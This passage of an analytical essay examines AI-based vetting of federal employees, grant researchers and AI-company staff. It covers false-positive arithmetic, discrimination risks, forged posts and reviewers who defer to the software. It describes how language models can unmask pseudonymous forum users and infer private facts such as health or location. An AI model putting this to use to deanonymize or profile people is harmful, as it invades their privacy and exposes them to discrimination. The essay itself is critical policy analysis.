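American employers usually avoid asking staff about their birthplace or marital status, because the question could be used as evidence in a discrimination case. A model that reads posts for threats may infer both. Deleting the obvious clues helps only partly. After a commercial tool removed place names and other identifying details from comments, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%.

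### Linking aliases to real people

Employees have been able to hide their opinions from an employer by posting under another name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested how well that still works. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they asked an AI agent with web access to name each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and made no guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

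Vetting would usually go the other way, from a known employee to an unknown account. In a second test, software searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. When set so that only 1% of its matches were wrong, it found the right account for 45% of the profiles. An older method that did not use language models found 0.1%.

These people had revealed who they were, so they had little reason to write cautiously. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are easier to identify than most. People who reveal less are also harder to match. One test split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles. The software matched 3% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48% of those whose profiles had at least ten, and one match in ten was wrong.

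In the LinkedIn test, 1% of matches were wrong, but everyone in the test had an account to find, which an employer could not count on. The software gave a wrong answer for about 0.5% of all the people it searched for. Suppose it does the same for people who have no account, and an employer with 10,000 staff searches a forum that only 200 of them use. It would find about 90 of the 200, along with about 46 accounts belonging to strangers, so about one match in three would be wrong. If only 20 employees used the forum, about five matches in six would be wrong.

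Directive 5 limits federal vetting to public posts, but posts under an alias are usually public. Better matching of aliases to people could therefore let agencies review more posts without any change in the rules.

### More people

In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to identify "automated vetting and continuous monitoring capabilities" for the academic research it funds, and to set up a common database of grants. Most of the affected researchers work for universities on publishable research, so they are not federal employees and do not need a clearance for it. The Pentagon has had minimum standards for vetting grant applicants since 2023 and can reject a proposal if it cannot reduce the risk enough, according to *DOD to Screen Researchers for Risky Foreign Ties* (Ambrose, 2023).

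*New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) credits the committee's investigation for the Pentagon's new research security measures. The committee had used AI tools for part of a report alleging that the Pentagon subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. Navy Times describes two mistakes in that report. The report named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. It also treated a paper on transistors as Pentagon-funded when the paper only cited Pentagon-funded work. Two mistakes don't give an error rate for the 1,400 papers, but both are easy to make when software or a hurried person treats a link between two names as proof of a relationship.

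Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to Navy Times. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said investigators had mistaken co-authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones. A model trained on publication records could easily learn to make the same errors.

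Part of the Pentagon's problem is missing information, which AI can't supply. About 80% of the Air Force funding transactions sampled by the inspector general lacked documents that can reveal conflicts of interest. Even with better records, it is difficult to tell whether federal research money reached a foreign entity of concern, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Research Security* (2024).

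Other checks on researchers are also spreading. In August 2026, the Pentagon ordered audits of some universities' foreign ties, a month after it updated a list of 130 foreign institutions it considers risky (Fortune, 2026). A university association objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. In October, the Transportation Department was using AI to look for links between research-grant applicants and potential adversaries (Graham, 2026, *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*). The government also plans to begin enrolling low-risk federal staff in continuous vetting in 2027.

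Nobody has established whether these checks treat researchers equally. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) examined the five agencies that provide over 94% of federal funding for outside research. All had some safeguards against discrimination, but none had assessed whether the safeguards work. China was involved in 570 of the 657 allegations of improper foreign influence at the National Institutes of Health, so a model trained on past allegations would probably learn to treat ties to China as a warning sign. Giving those ties some weight may be justified, since Chinese recruitment programmes may target ethnically Chinese scientists.

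A flagged researcher may also have less control over the response than a flagged employee. Agencies told GAO that universities usually answer the allegations because they hold the grants. Others told GAO that a university may put its relationship with the funder ahead of defending the researcher.

### More data

Federal vetting mostly uses official records, but vendors offer agencies other kinds of data. Babel Street (2025) advertises real-time monitoring of open-source data for vetting federal employees and contractors. According to GAO, the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation already check research proposals against both commercial and public information. Directive 5 covers data that anyone can buy, so it could cover data brokers' records that are relevant to a clearance.

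Private employers can go further, because they control the systems their staff use. Insider-risk products already cover emails and chats, and some monitoring tools can record workers' locations. A language model makes it practical to read all of this together. Location records might show that an accountant spends every Tuesday morning at a hospital, and she might mention in messages that she feels sick on Wednesdays. Neither fact reveals much alone, but a model could infer from both that she is having chemotherapy.

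Adding sources can also create more false alerts. If each of seven sources wrongly flags 1% of harmless people, and the errors are independent, 6.8% of harmless people will have at least one flag. With 15 sources, the share is 14%. An employer could require two sources to agree, which would cut the figures to 0.2% and about 1%. But errors are often linked. If a stranger's bankruptcy is mistakenly attached to an employee, it can appear in a credit file, a court database and a broker's profile, and look like three separate confirmations.

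### More uses

Users can change what a language model looks for by editing a sentence in its instructions, whereas older software needed new training or new keywords. On the earlier assumptions, an agency that already held a million employees' posts could pay $100,000 to find out who had criticised a minister in the past month, and a company could do the same for complaints about pay.

Security checks on grants can come close to political ones. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team helped cancel tens of millions of dollars in university research grants at the Transportation Department in 2025, according to *Inside DOGE's hunt for 'woke' transportation research funding* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2025). Officials can cancel grants for political reasons without AI, but the department's new screening tool would make it easier to search for grants to cancel on those grounds. The housing department planned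 to have an AI system analyse every cheque its grant recipients write, starting at the end of September 2026. The system is meant to review spending, but experts feared it could be politicised and could harm small organisations, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026).

Intelligibberish's *Inside HHS's AI-Powered Ideological Screening of Federal Grants* (2026) makes a more direct allegation, that the health department has used software from the data company Palantir to screen grants for ideology. Intelligibberish is an anonymous website, so the allegation needs better evidence. None of these examples involves vetting employees' opinions, and the 2025 reports of such monitoring at the Environmental Protection Agency remain unconfirmed.

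### Vetting at AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced models have a strong security reason to watch some of their own staff. Someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could copy them and run the model without the company's safeguards. A 2024 RAND study on securing model weights recommended running insider-threat programmes and letting fewer people access the weights.

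The second measure may well do more than broad vetting. If only 40 of a company's 4,000 employees can access the model weights, the company can watch those 40 closely and has little reason to read the posts of the other 3,960. When Anthropic strengthened its security in 2025, it said it was requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data could leave its network.

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, supports the same approach. According to prosecutors, he copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account for about a year, while a colleague scanned his badge to make him appear to be at the office when he was in China. The useful evidence was in upload and login records, and finding it did not require information about his opinions or credit score.

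Vetting that relies on nationality would also make it harder for these companies to recruit from abroad, as they do heavily. Navy Times cites figures showing that, among researchers educated in China whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference, about 30% were still in China in 2019 and 68% in 2025. Better jobs in China may explain much of the change, but a company that treats Chinese-born applicants as suspects gives them another reason to stay away.

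### What better models could improve

More capable AI could also make vetting less harmful, most clearly by reducing false alerts. A careful model should notice that a paper cites Pentagon-funded work but did not receive Pentagon money. It should also notice when an intruder is using an innocent employee's account, as two models did in the *OrgForge-IT* test. If a strong model reread all 720,000 flags from the earlier table and correctly cleared 90% of them, the cost of human review would fall from $9.4 million to $0.9 million. At ten cents per flag, the rereading would cost $72,000.

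For this to work, the second reading must catch mistakes that the first one made. A model that misreads a dialect will probably misread it again. The file must also contain the necessary facts, and it often doesn't if nobody has spoken to the employee. And the employer must not use the savings to vet more people. An employer that halves its false-positive rate but triples the number of people it vets will produce 50% more false alerts.

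The second possible gain is privacy. If software read a million people's posts and flagged 0.4% of those people each month, human reviewers would see material about only 4,000 of them. That is better than having a colleague browse everyone's messages, provided that nobody can later search what the software read. The AI company may also keep copies. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, though it is introducing a way for large customers to store that data on their own systems. Employees may not feel any better about being monitored by software, since Schlund and Zitek found resistance to algorithmic monitoring.

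Software can also be easier to audit than people. An auditor can run the paired-file test suggested for DCSA on a model a thousand times, whereas a human adjudicator cannot forget a case and decide it again with a different name on the file. The test requires the agency to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it read, including records it set aside. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, because it may not describe what produced the result.

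Auditors also need written rules to compare the results with. *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (DOE Office of Inspector General, January 2026) recommended changes to help ensure that the department's research-security office has formal policies and applies its reviews consistently. The Pentagon told Navy Times that it does not disclose the criteria or weights in its threat assessments, whether people or software carry them out. Secrecy is reasonable to the extent that a spy could use the criteria to avoid detection, but an inspector general with the right clearances could still test the system and publish its error rates.

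### Forged posts and deferential reviewers

Anyone with a grudge can open an account in a colleague's name, copy a photo and employer from LinkedIn, and post threats. AI makes it easy to add months of believable history. A system that links accounts to employees by small personal details would find the details the forger had planted. If one employee in 10,000 were targeted this way each year, a workforce of a million would have 100 victims. Herbig's count suggests fewer than one new spy a year among the same number of people, so a system looking for spies could find far more forgeries than spies.

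Because posts can be forged, an employee who did write a damaging post can also claim that it is fake. To check this, reviewers would need evidence from outside the post, such as the platform's login records, which an employer usually cannot obtain.

People who use these tools generally agree that humans should make the final judgement. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, described automated vetting as support for human analysts and said the two together are "incredibly powerful". Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, would limit AI to laborious tasks, such as comparing names in disclosure forms with blacklists, and have people check its work. Both approaches depend on reviewers being willing to disagree with the software.

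In the first worked example, a reviewer with independent evidence raised precision from 0.9% to 14%. Suppose the reviewer instead reads a model's fluent summary and accepts it without checking in 80% of cases, reviewing the rest as carefully as before. About 810 of the 1,000 harmless people with a flag would remain under suspicion, and precision would be 1.1%, barely higher than with no review. The agency's records would look the same as if the reviewer had checked every case carefully.

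An agency can measure this by planting cases with known mistakes in the reviewers' work. Out of 100 planted false alerts, a reviewer who checks every case as carefully as in the example would clear about 95, while one who accepts four in five summaries without checking them would clear about 19.
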